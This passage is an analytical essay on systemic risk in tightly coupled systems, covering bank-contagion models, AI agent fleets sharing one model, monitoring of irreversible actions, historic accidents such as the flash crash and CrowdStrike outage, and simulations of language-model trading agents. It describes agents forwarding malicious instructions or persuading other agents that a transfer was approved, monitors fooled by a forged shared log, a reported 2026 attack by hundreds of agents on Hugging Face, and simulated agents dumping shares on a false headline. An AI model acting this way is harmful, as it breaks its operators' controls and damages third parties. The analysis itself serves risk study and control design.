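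Cutting a network's links helps much less if R stays above the threshold of 1 than if it falls below. If R is 3, cutting the links by a third lowers it to 2 and reduces the reach of a large outbreak from 94 percent of the network to 80 percent. If R is 1.4, the same proportional cut lowers it to just over 0.9 and eliminates large outbreaks. A regulator needs an estimate of R to know which result to expect.

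Delay alone does not change R, and the same failures happen later. But it can give operators time to act. If each round of failures takes one second, ten rounds are over before anyone notices, whereas at ten minutes a round they take an hour and forty minutes. If operators use that time to disconnect the affected systems, they lower the chance of transmission and therefore R.

### Links that share losses

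The formula for R treats every link as a channel for harm and treats the chance of transmission as fixed. Both assumptions are doubtful for loans between banks, because spreading the same amount of lending over more banks can make each loan less dangerous to the lender. For example, a bank might have lent $20 million to other banks and be able to lose $5 million before it fails. If it has lent $10 million to each of two banks, it fails when either of them does. If it has lent $2 million to each of ten, it survives two failures but not a third.

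Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, built a general model of banks tied together in this way and found that contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it does happen. They call this a robust-yet-fragile tendency. The bank with ten borrowers illustrates why. It withstands isolated failures, but once several banks are in trouble together, it is exposed to many of them, and so is every other bank. Gai and Kapadia also concluded that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to whether it would withstand the next one.

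*Contagion in financial systems* (2017) notes that creditors in the model lose their entire claim when a borrower fails, whereas real creditors usually recover something. *Systemic Risk* (2019) objects that the model's banks are all the same size and randomly linked, while real networks have a few very large and very connected banks. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) reworked the model with uneven networks, which withstand the failure of a random bank better and the failure of a highly connected one worse. In these networks, larger reserves at a few big banks considerably reduce the chance of contagion. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) found that networks with the same average number of links can amplify a shock very differently. A rule that only caps the number of links per system would ignore how the links are distributed and where reserves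 are held.

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi compared networks of identical banks that differ only in who lends to whom. They proved that the network in which every bank lends to every other is the safest for losses up to a certain size, but among the least safe for larger losses. That size is the total amount that all the banks together have left after paying depositors and other outside creditors.

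This example applies the rules of their model to invented figures. Ten banks each have $10 million to spare and lend much larger sums to one another. One of them loses $55 million. After using its own $10 million, it cannot repay the other $45 million. If the banks lend in a ring, a single creditor bears the whole $45 million, fails, and passes on $35 million to the next, and so on until the sixth bank absorbs the last $5 million. If the other nine banks share the $45 million equally, each loses $5 million and none of them fails. A loss of $120 million exceeds the $100 million that the banks have between them, and all ten fail in either arrangement.

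| How the ten banks lend to one another | Failures after a $55 million loss | Failures after a $120 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each to one neighbour | 5 | 10 |
| Each to all nine others | 1 | 10 |
| In two separate groups of five, each to the other four | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows both the benefit and the drawback of compartments. Splitting the banks into two groups saves five of them from the huge $120 million loss, but it turns one failure into five after the moderate loss, because the banks in the other group cannot help. The split also shifts more of the $120 million loss onto outside creditors such as depositors. They bear $20 million if all ten banks are connected and $70 million if there are two groups, since the five surviving banks keep their $50 million. Acemoglu and colleagues still count fewer failures as a gain for society, because each bank that fails has to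 abandon a long-term project, but the depositors of the failed banks might disagree.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had already guessed in 2009 that "connections serve as shock-absorbers" only within a certain range, and Acemoglu and colleagues present their theorem as confirmation. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane and the ecologist Robert May argued for a more modular financial system, drawing on ecology and the study of epidemics, where divisions stop a local failure from spreading. Dirk Helbing's *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013) extended the concern to strongly connected networks in general, including power and supply networks, and favoured designs that can separate into parts before a failure spreads through them.

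Whether to separate systems depends on which losses one most wants to avoid. Separation may be worth the additional small failures it causes if moderate losses are common and recoverable, while total collapse is rare and unrecoverable. A connection that closes only under stress would be better than one that is always open or always closed, provided that someone could judge the size of a loss before it spread.

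The effect of dense links also depends on what travels along them. When ten creditors share a loss, each bears only part of it, and a surge of power or a backlog of work can be divided in the same way. But an agent that forwards a malicious instruction to ten others sends each of them a full copy, so adding recipients doesn't reduce the harm to any one of them. For faults that copy themselves, the simple formula for R is more accurate, and the argument that dense links help by sharing losses mostly doesn't apply. Networks of AI agents will carry both kinds of fault, so the same rule may not suit both payments and messages.

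### Walls and a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee apply the spreading model to what they call a fleet, a population of AI agents that may share the same underlying model. With R at 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80 percent of the fleet. If the operator divides the fleet into 16 sealed segments, an outbreak reaches at most 5 percent of the fleet because it cannot leave the segment where it starts. Within that segment, it is as severe as it would be without the division.

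An attacker who plants a fault in all 16 segments brings the figure back to 80 percent. The barriers between segments also have to block every route a fault can take. Agents can spread faults through shared passwords and software tools, but also through persuasion, as when a compromised agent tells another that a transfer has already been approved and the second agent makes it. In one example, the technical links alone give an R of 0.8, which is below the threshold for a large outbreak. Persuasion adds 0.4, which raises R above the threshold to 1.2, and a large outbreak then reaches 31 percent of the fleet. Adding the two figures assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes. If it can only pass on the persuasion, R is the larger of the two figures, and this fleet would stay below the threshold.

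Dividing a system into segments does not protect against a fault in the shared model, because the fault is already in every segment. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent independently causes 0.15 units of harm on average, and that there is a 3 percent chance of a shared fault that adds one unit of harm to every agent at once. The average harm per agent is then 0.18 units. The shared fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, so the average harm per agent in that group is 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75 units. This figure stays close to 0.75 in any fleet of at least a few hundred agents. Without the shared fault, random differences between agents would average out as the fleet grew, and the figure would fall towards 0.15.

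Moving some of the agents to a different model lowers that floor, and so does removing their access to the dangerous action. Both measures have the same effect in the formula, so exposing half as many agents does as much as halving the excess chance that each one acts. Nagaraj and Lee call the first measure segmentation as well, although it changes which model the agents run on rather than which agents can reach each other. None of the limits described so far would cap the share of agents that depend on one model, although on this analysis such a cap would reduce a danger that delays and walls do not affect.

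Using different models may not be enough either. If agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad, their behaviour converges. In the numerical example, where agents share no model, prompt or tool, harm in the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.29, against an average of 0.17. Having separate groups of agents face separate conditions would reduce the gap, but slowly, and a market-wide panic would affect every group at once. The result assumes that deference rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture and which no experiment had tested when they wrote.

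They say that all of the numbers are illustrative, chosen to show the structure of the argument, and that none comes from a real deployment or market. The random network is an idealisation, and the exact threshold would differ in a real one. The chance of a shared fault is especially hard to estimate, because a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none. The logic about shared faults is sound without the numbers, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether the ceiling on one model's share should be 20 percent or 80.

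### Actions that nobody can undo

The trade between slower agents and faster monitors applies to harm that someone can reverse. Some actions are irreversible, such as completing a payment or deleting a database that has no backup. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if such actions occur at random at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one over a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), regardless of how much monitoring there is. At a rate of 1 percent a year, the chance over ten years is about 9.5 percent.

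The proof is short because it depends almost entirely on one assumption, as they acknowledge. They assume that the action takes no time and that its rate depends only on what the agent has permission to do. A monitor that learns of the action when it happens is therefore too late to stop it. The assumption describes a sudden, isolated mistake quite well, but it fits less well when an agent shows signs of trouble beforehand. A bank that suspends an agent after three odd transfers has presumably prevented some later ones, and the assumption rules out that benefit.

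Nagaraj and Lee also consider actions that take some time to become final. The monitor then has a chance to intervene, and that chance improves as the interval grows beyond the time needed to detect and react. A compulsory settlement delay deliberately creates such an interval. They class it as prevention rather than monitoring because it changes what the agent can do. Their analysis is the best theoretical support for the clearance periods that Reid and colleagues suggest, and it gives a rule for how long those periods should be. In the trading example, a ten-second hold would be ample with the fast monitor, but even 15 minutes would be too short with the one that takes a reading every 30 seconds.

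Existing practice fits the theory. Trading firms put hard caps on order size at the gateway, before orders reach the market, because nobody can recall a filled order. Companies that use coding agents take away credentials that would let an agent destroy live data. Nagaraj and Lee regard these as the natural controls for irreversible actions, and the calculations suggest they are right, even if the theorem understates what a monitor can do.

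Adding more monitors to a circuit breaker helps little if they all rely on the same stream of data. If five monitors read the same activity log, a forged log gives all five false readings. Random error can also be shared. Suppose half of the random error variance in each monitor's readings is common to all of them. Averaging five readings leaves 60 percent of the original variance, and averaging an unlimited number still leaves 50 percent.

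### Are such accidents inevitable?

In all of these models, someone could in principle choose safe values for the delay, the number of links or the size of a segment. Perrow made the stronger claim that where complexity and tight coupling meet, a major accident is almost certain to happen eventually. But "eventually" can mean a long time. An accident with a 1 percent chance each year has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century, and thirty years without one would be weak evidence either way. Critics fairly object that this makes the claim hard to refute.

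The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating small anomalies as warnings.

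They also had an answer to a problem that Perrow thought could not be solved. Tightly coupled systems need central command because there is no time to confer, but complex systems need local discretion because only the people on the spot can see what is going wrong. The carriers switched between the two. Orders came down the ranks in routine work, but when the pace picked up, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a very junior sailor who saw a hazard on the flight deck could stop the landings.

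The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of any accidental detonation or launch seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of close calls, some of which the safety arrangements had helped to cause, and concluded that Perrow's account fitted the record better. Three Mile Island, however, is poor evidence that accidents are inevitable if, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued, better management would have acted on the warnings from earlier failures of the same kind.

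Commercial aviation also counts against the more pessimistic reading of Perrow. The pilot and journalist William Langewiesche wrote in 2014 that safety had improved fivefold since automated cockpits were first introduced in the 1980s, even though crews were often confused by what the automation was doing. Safety can evidently improve alongside complex automation, at least where an industry investigates every crash and keeps its aircraft well apart.

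The Berkeley group's remedies are hardest to apply when systems have separate owners. An aircraft carrier has one captain, one training programme and a crew who will all suffer if the ship burns. The bank, the payment service and the agent's developer in the washing-machine example shared none of these, and nobody could stop the process as a sailor can stop the landings. The remedies also need time, because people have to notice an anomaly before they can act on it. A speed limit could provide that time, in which case slowing systems down would be a condition for high reliability rather than an alternative to it.

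Perrow's account also applies to the limits themselves. Safety devices add parts with interactions of their own, and owners sometimes neglect maintenance because they trust the backup. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of a safety feature. On this view, a simple limit such as a fixed ten-minute wait has an advantage over a more sophisticated one because it has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues describe have hidden and shifting thresholds, automatic quarantines and a procedure for reopening. They could contain problems that a fixed wait would miss, but they would also form a complex and tightly coupled system, and would need to be tested as one.

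## What past accidents show

Accident inquiries provide real values for some quantities that models do not specify, such as how quickly an error grew and how long people took to understand it. In the flash crash, the Knight Capital failure, the 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike outage, software did damage faster than people could follow. By contrast, the stock market crash of 1987 and the financial crisis of 2008 spread through tight links without depending on machine speed.

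| Accident | How fast it unfolded | Main links | When a person could have stepped in | Limit that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 36 minutes, with the steepest futures fall in half a second | Traders active in both futures and shares | In the first 13 minutes | A slower sell program, or one pause for all markets |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm's connection to the exchanges | Before trading opened, or at any time after | A hard cap on the firm's positions |
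| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | Two hours of decline, then a six-minute cascade | Power lines | Until about 4:05 p.m. | Cutting off a few customers early |
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | Automatic updates from one supplier | Before release | Release in stages |
| Stock market crash, 19 October 1987 | One trading day, after several days of falls | A selling strategy that many funds shared | Throughout | Possibly a pause |
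| Financial crisis, 2007–2008 | More than a year | Loans, guarantees and shared mortgage losses | For months | Limits on borrowing and exposure |

### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Europe's economy, a mutual fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of what followed, written by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The regulators did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

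The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a positive feedback loop, because when the first buyers resold their contracts, volume rose and the program sold faster. Much of the reselling was between high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the official account.

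By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The price then dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Nearly half of that drop happened in five thousandths of a second.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped all trades in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with a single-price auction and, according to the exchange's owner, CME Group, rose by more than 40 points.

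Of these accidents, this one offers the most encouragement for circuit breakers, but it is a single case, and the price might have recovered anyway once it had fallen far enough to attract buyers. If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders accumulate while selling could not push the price lower, since five seconds is too short for anyone to diagnose a market. Regulators took much longer to understand what had happened. Their staffs published the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days, warning that trading data were not standardised and that later analysis might change the findings. The final report came out on 30 September, according to the index page for the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, nearly five months after a crash that lasted 36 minutes.

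The pause applied only to futures, and the selling had already spread to shares. Some traders had bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which is normally a harmless way to keep the two prices in line. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell a further 573 points in the five minutes from 2:42 p.m. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

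The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, but rival exchanges had no duty to do the same and went on trading those shares. Any limit that one owner applies only to its own part of a system of systems has this weakness. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wanted a more standardised approach, and his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices became too volatile. Regulators later adopted rules along these lines.

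The crash might not have happened if the program had sold more slowly. Within the previous year, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts in a little over five hours, using some orders entered by hand and programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes, or roughly 3,750 contracts a minute instead of 250. The comparison is imperfect because 6 May was unusually turbulent even before the sale began, but it suggests that the pace of the whole sale mattered more than the speed of each order. A speed bump that held each order for a few thousandths of a second would hardly have affected a program that set its pace by the minute.

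### The dispute over fast traders

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale had caused the crash. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company argued that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had risen during part of its selling. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, blamed a fast trader instead. He said in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that this trader had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buy orders.

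Kirilenko and colleagues obtained confidential records of every E-mini trade over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts, which was better data than most participants in this argument had. They defined intermediaries as accounts that had traded heavily on the three days before the crash without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

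That relationship was the same for the high-frequency traders during the crash as on the earlier days, but it changed for the slower intermediaries. The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell from 34 to 29 percent on the day of the crash. Their net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. But Kirilenko and colleagues add that shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell substantially further.

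The fact that these traders kept to their usual pattern is only a partial defence of them. They tend to buy as the price rises and sell as it falls, over a second or so. On a calm day, others take the other side of those trades. Selling 2,000 contracts can push the price down further when the remaining buy orders are dwindling towards 1,050. Prices and holdings affect each other, so the statistical method cannot show which caused the other, and Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it.

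Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. They argued that these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) had already concluded from the final report that there was "no one culprit", which still seems the safest reading.

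The dispute matters for the choice of limit. Regulators should restrict large automated orders if the size and pace of the fund's sale were to blame, but a short delay on every order would be more relevant if fast traders were. A circuit breaker has the advantage of working without an answer to that question, since the pause in futures trading began without any information about who was selling or why.

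### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was solely responsible for its accident, which came from one faulty system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

Knight Capital stopped using a piece of trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers. The code split each customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and never retested the old code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the setting that had activated the old code. A technician failed to install the new software on one of the eight servers, and no one checked the installation.

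When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code on that server, which began sending small orders repeatedly. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, which pushed it "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

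People had several chances to intervene. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and no one acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff noticed the unwanted positions as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, lagged in heavy trading, and had no connection to the system that sent orders. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

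That last mistake resembles the operators' response at Three Mile Island. It also shows why a kill switch needs a rule for when to use it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

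An automatic limit would have worked far better. The account that collected the unwanted shares already had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a hard block at $2 million would have stopped the system in about a second. A simpler check, comparing the shares sent to market with the shares customers had ordered, would have caught the error at any speed. A general cap on trading rates would have been clumsier, because the same system normally handled about 1 percent of US share trading.

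Knight bore most of the cost. But in 37 stocks, its orders made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. The error spread through Knight's links to the rest of the market, but it did not set off similar failures at other firms.

### One update, eight million machines

The CrowdStrike outage was much wider because so many organisations depended on one supplier. Airlines, hospitals, banks and others run CrowdStrike's security software, which receives frequent small updates describing new methods of attack. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of update with 21 fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests missed this because they let the 21st field match anything, so the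 program never had to look for the missing value.

On 19 July an update did require the 21st value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). People responded fairly quickly, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then.

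Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it but did little for those that already had. The software starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again on every restart, and technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

The fault reached every affected computer directly from CrowdStrike, just as the shared-model fault in Nagaraj and Lee's calculations comes from a single source. Isolating customers' machines from one another would therefore have made no difference, but limiting how fast CrowdStrike sent out the update could have helped. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had waited to see the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases of this kind,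 with a waiting period after each stage, and gave customers more control over when they receive these updates.

Staging an update helps only if the fault appears during the wait between stages. Knight had also installed its new software in stages, over several days, but found no problem because the dangerous code stayed dormant until the first eligible orders arrived. CrowdStrike's mismatch had gone undetected through several earlier releases. Staging also delays protection against new attacks for the machines in the last group.

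### Two hours of warning, then seconds

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for four days, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power (which maintains the voltage on a network) in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

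FirstEnergy's control-room computers began to fail at 2:14 p.m., and its operators did not realise their alarms had stopped working. From 3:05, three of its high-voltage lines switched off after sagging into trees the company had not trimmed. Power shifted to smaller lines, which started to fail as well. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators did not grasp how serious the situation was.

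At 4:05:57 another major line switched off, and from then on the failure spread automatically. Shortly after 4:10, lines tripped across Michigan, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast broke away from the rest of the eastern grid, all within ten seconds. By 4:12 the affected region had split into electrical islands.

People therefore had nearly two hours to act before the cascade and no realistic chance to stop it once it began. In the error-growth model, the fault doubled slowly at first, but the time needed to correct it was effectively unlimited because nobody knew about it. A working alarm would have helped more than any delay. The causes that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified included inadequate awareness of the state of the grid and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators, who were supposed to watch over several utilities at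 once.

The devices that switch off an overloaded line act in a fraction of a second, before the current can damage it. If all of them had required a person to act, the grid might have lost equipment that takes months to replace. But some of them did spread the failure, because they registered heavy flows as a short circuit and disconnected lines that could have kept running for longer. Engineers could sensibly have given a longer delay to those devices, but not to the rest.

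Investigators of the 2003 Northeast blackout found that faster action would probably have stopped the cascade. They estimated that it would have taken cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m., or about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. An operator could have done this, or an automatic device that disconnected some customers when the voltage dropped too far.

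The links between utilities also had mixed effects. They carried the failure from Ohio to New York within minutes, though they normally let one region borrow power from another. The northeast's separation protected the rest of the eastern grid but left many of the newly isolated areas without enough generation to keep running. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for banks linked by loans.

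### Crashes that did not need fast machines

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The fall took a full trading day and followed several days of heavy losses, so people had time to see it coming. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds sold index futures as share prices fell in order to limit their losses. Computers calculated how much to sell, but the danger came from how many funds followed the same rule, because each round of selling lowered prices and led the funds to sell more. The task force estimated that the strategy covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares.

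Delays made matters worse. The volume of orders overwhelmed the New York Stock Exchange, which reported some trades more than an hour late, so investors had to decide whether to sell on the basis of old prices. Such delays destabilise a correcting loop, because buyers who might have stepped in could not tell what shares cost. The computers may not have mattered at all, however. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that nearly all of them fell sharply that month, and those with computer-directed trading did no worse than the others.

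The financial crisis of 2008 was slower still. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their US mortgage investments, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt thirteen months later. Losses spread through loans between banks, guarantees that the insurer AIG had sold on mortgage securities, and the fear that any institution might be holding the same bad assets. The commission that Congress appointed to investigate concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that people had caused it, rather than "computer models gone haywire".

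A delay of seconds or hours would have been useless. Limits on coupling are more relevant, such as a cap on how much one bank may owe another or a requirement to hold more money against guarantees. But managers and regulators had months to impose such limits and made little use of the time, because they did not believe the losses would be so large.

The same may be true of AI agents. According to a METR investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two, so people seem to have lacked accurate information about the attack more than they lacked time to respond.

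### The accidents that speed prevented

All these cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. Uneventful operation doesn't prompt long inquiries, so the cases are a poor guide to how often fast, tightly linked systems fail. Almost all modern share trading is fast, so almost any modern crash will involve fast trading, whether or not speed contributed to it. To learn whether speed raises the risk, one would need to know how slower markets fared under the same strain.

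The accident record also leaves out disasters that fast automated responses prevented. When a power line disconnects in time, there is no blackout to investigate, and an attack that a CrowdStrike update blocks within minutes rarely makes the news. As a hypothetical example, suppose that holding every update for an hour would prevent one crash of eight million machines every ten years, an average of 800,000 machines a year. If the company sends 1,000 updates a year, and each delay lets attackers into 80 machines that the update would have protected, the delays would allow 80,000 break-ins a year. Holding updates would then be worthwhile only if a break-in did less than ten times the damage of one machine crashing. The published inquiry does not give the number of break-ins or the damage each would do.

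Another weakness of counterfactuals is that nobody can test them. Knight's losses under a hard limit are easy to estimate because the limit would have acted on Knight's own orders. The effect of halting all shares at 2:45 on 6 May 2010 is much harder to estimate, because traders who expected a halt might have rushed to sell before it or bought with more confidence.

Inquiries also favour the narrowest remedy. With hindsight, trimming some trees would have prevented the blackout, a second technician would have prevented Knight's losses, and one more test would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Each of these fixes costs less than slowing a whole system down, but that is a strong argument against general limits only if people can identify the faults in advance. Ten months before its collapse, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data, and it responded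 by fixing that particular error. The SEC criticised it for failing to ask whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any source. A hard limit on positions would have worked against both errors, and Knight could have set one without foreseeing either.

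## What simulations and laboratory experiments show

In a simulated market, an experimenter can repeat the same shock and the same random noise while changing only how often the traders decide or what stops them, which is impossible with a real event such as the flash crash. But the experimenter has to assume how the market works and how the traders behave. Recent experiments make the traders' behavior less arbitrary by copying the decisions of real language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

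### One false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every description, the model managed 300 shares in a company, saw recent prices and had to give one order to buy, sell or hold. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

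DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. The sales covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. All three models also sold in response to a real hoax, the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini did better with a false tweet about Barack Obama from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, selling in only 28 percent of cases and usually identifying the hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96 percent of cases. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

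Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a single share worth $100. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, roughly the time a popular open-source trading agent needs, and the agents' turns are staggered. They trade against value traders, simple programs that buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. After the false headline, the market crashed in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents copied. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6 percent on average.

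Selling about the same number of shares faster pushes the simulated price down several times as far, and the market's settings largely explain why. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is too low. If one program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, their buying matches its selling once the price is down by $2.50, and the simulated price did fall by 2.6 percent. The 400 agents together also hold 120,000 shares, but they sell nearly all of them within four minutes. That is almost 500 a second, enough to push the price down by about $6 even if the orders arrived evenly. They arrive in clumps, so the price falls further. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 suggested the same effect, but on a turbulent day, and the simulation produces it without that turbulence.

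### Selling into a fall

The agents can also do harm when nobody deceives them. In another test, a program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 9.2 percent, about as much as in 2010. Luna's agents made no difference, because Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold when the price had dropped sharply and its shares were losing money, and 400 of its agents deepened the fall to 17.3 percent. Their owners ended up 6.9 percent worse off than an investor who had kept their shares. Gemini bought during some of the drops, and 400 of its agents deepened the fall only to 10.8 percent.

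Wang and Saxena then changed how often the 400 DeepSeek agents decide. The fall in price reached 24.6 percent when the agents decided every 120 seconds instead of every 240, and 35.9 percent when they decided every 60 seconds. Faster agents sell while the price is still dropping, and their sales add to the drop that the next agents react to. The test isolates the effect of speed, because only the interval changes while the agents, the shock and the noise stay the same. However, the intervals range from one to four minutes, so the result has no bearing on a speed bump that holds orders for a few thousandths of a second.

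Spreading the orders out helped less as the number of agents grew. With 400 agents, giving each one its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds reduced the share of runs in which the false headline crashed the market from 100 percent to 13 percent. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97 percent of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

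The value traders can absorb 400 shares a second before the price falls by $5, so 400 agents need at least five minutes to sell everything safely, and 800 agents need at least ten. A safe delay therefore depends on how many agents hold the same share, which nobody is likely to know in advance when the agents have separate owners.

### Why the exchanges' pause misses the crash

US exchanges pause trading in a single share when its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. When Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market, it triggered no pauses in 300 headline runs. They set the band at 5 percent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. The agents take four minutes to sell, so the average falls along with the price. If the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 over those four minutes, the five-minute average ends at $96.80 and the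 bottom of the band at $91.96, just below the price. A drop to $92 in ten seconds would have hit the band at about $95.

A rule designed to catch sudden falls missed this one because the agents were too slow. It did help in the 2010-sized crash, where it paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9 percent instead of 17.3 percent.

Two other controls worked much better. Both operate outside the language model, so they act without waiting for its next decision, and text in a headline cannot override them. The first blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if, within 60 seconds, the price falls by three standard deviations of its movement in a calm market, which is roughly 20 cents with these settings. The second caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3 percent.

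| Rule in force, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall after the false headline | After a sale of 120,000 shares | In the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US single-share pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
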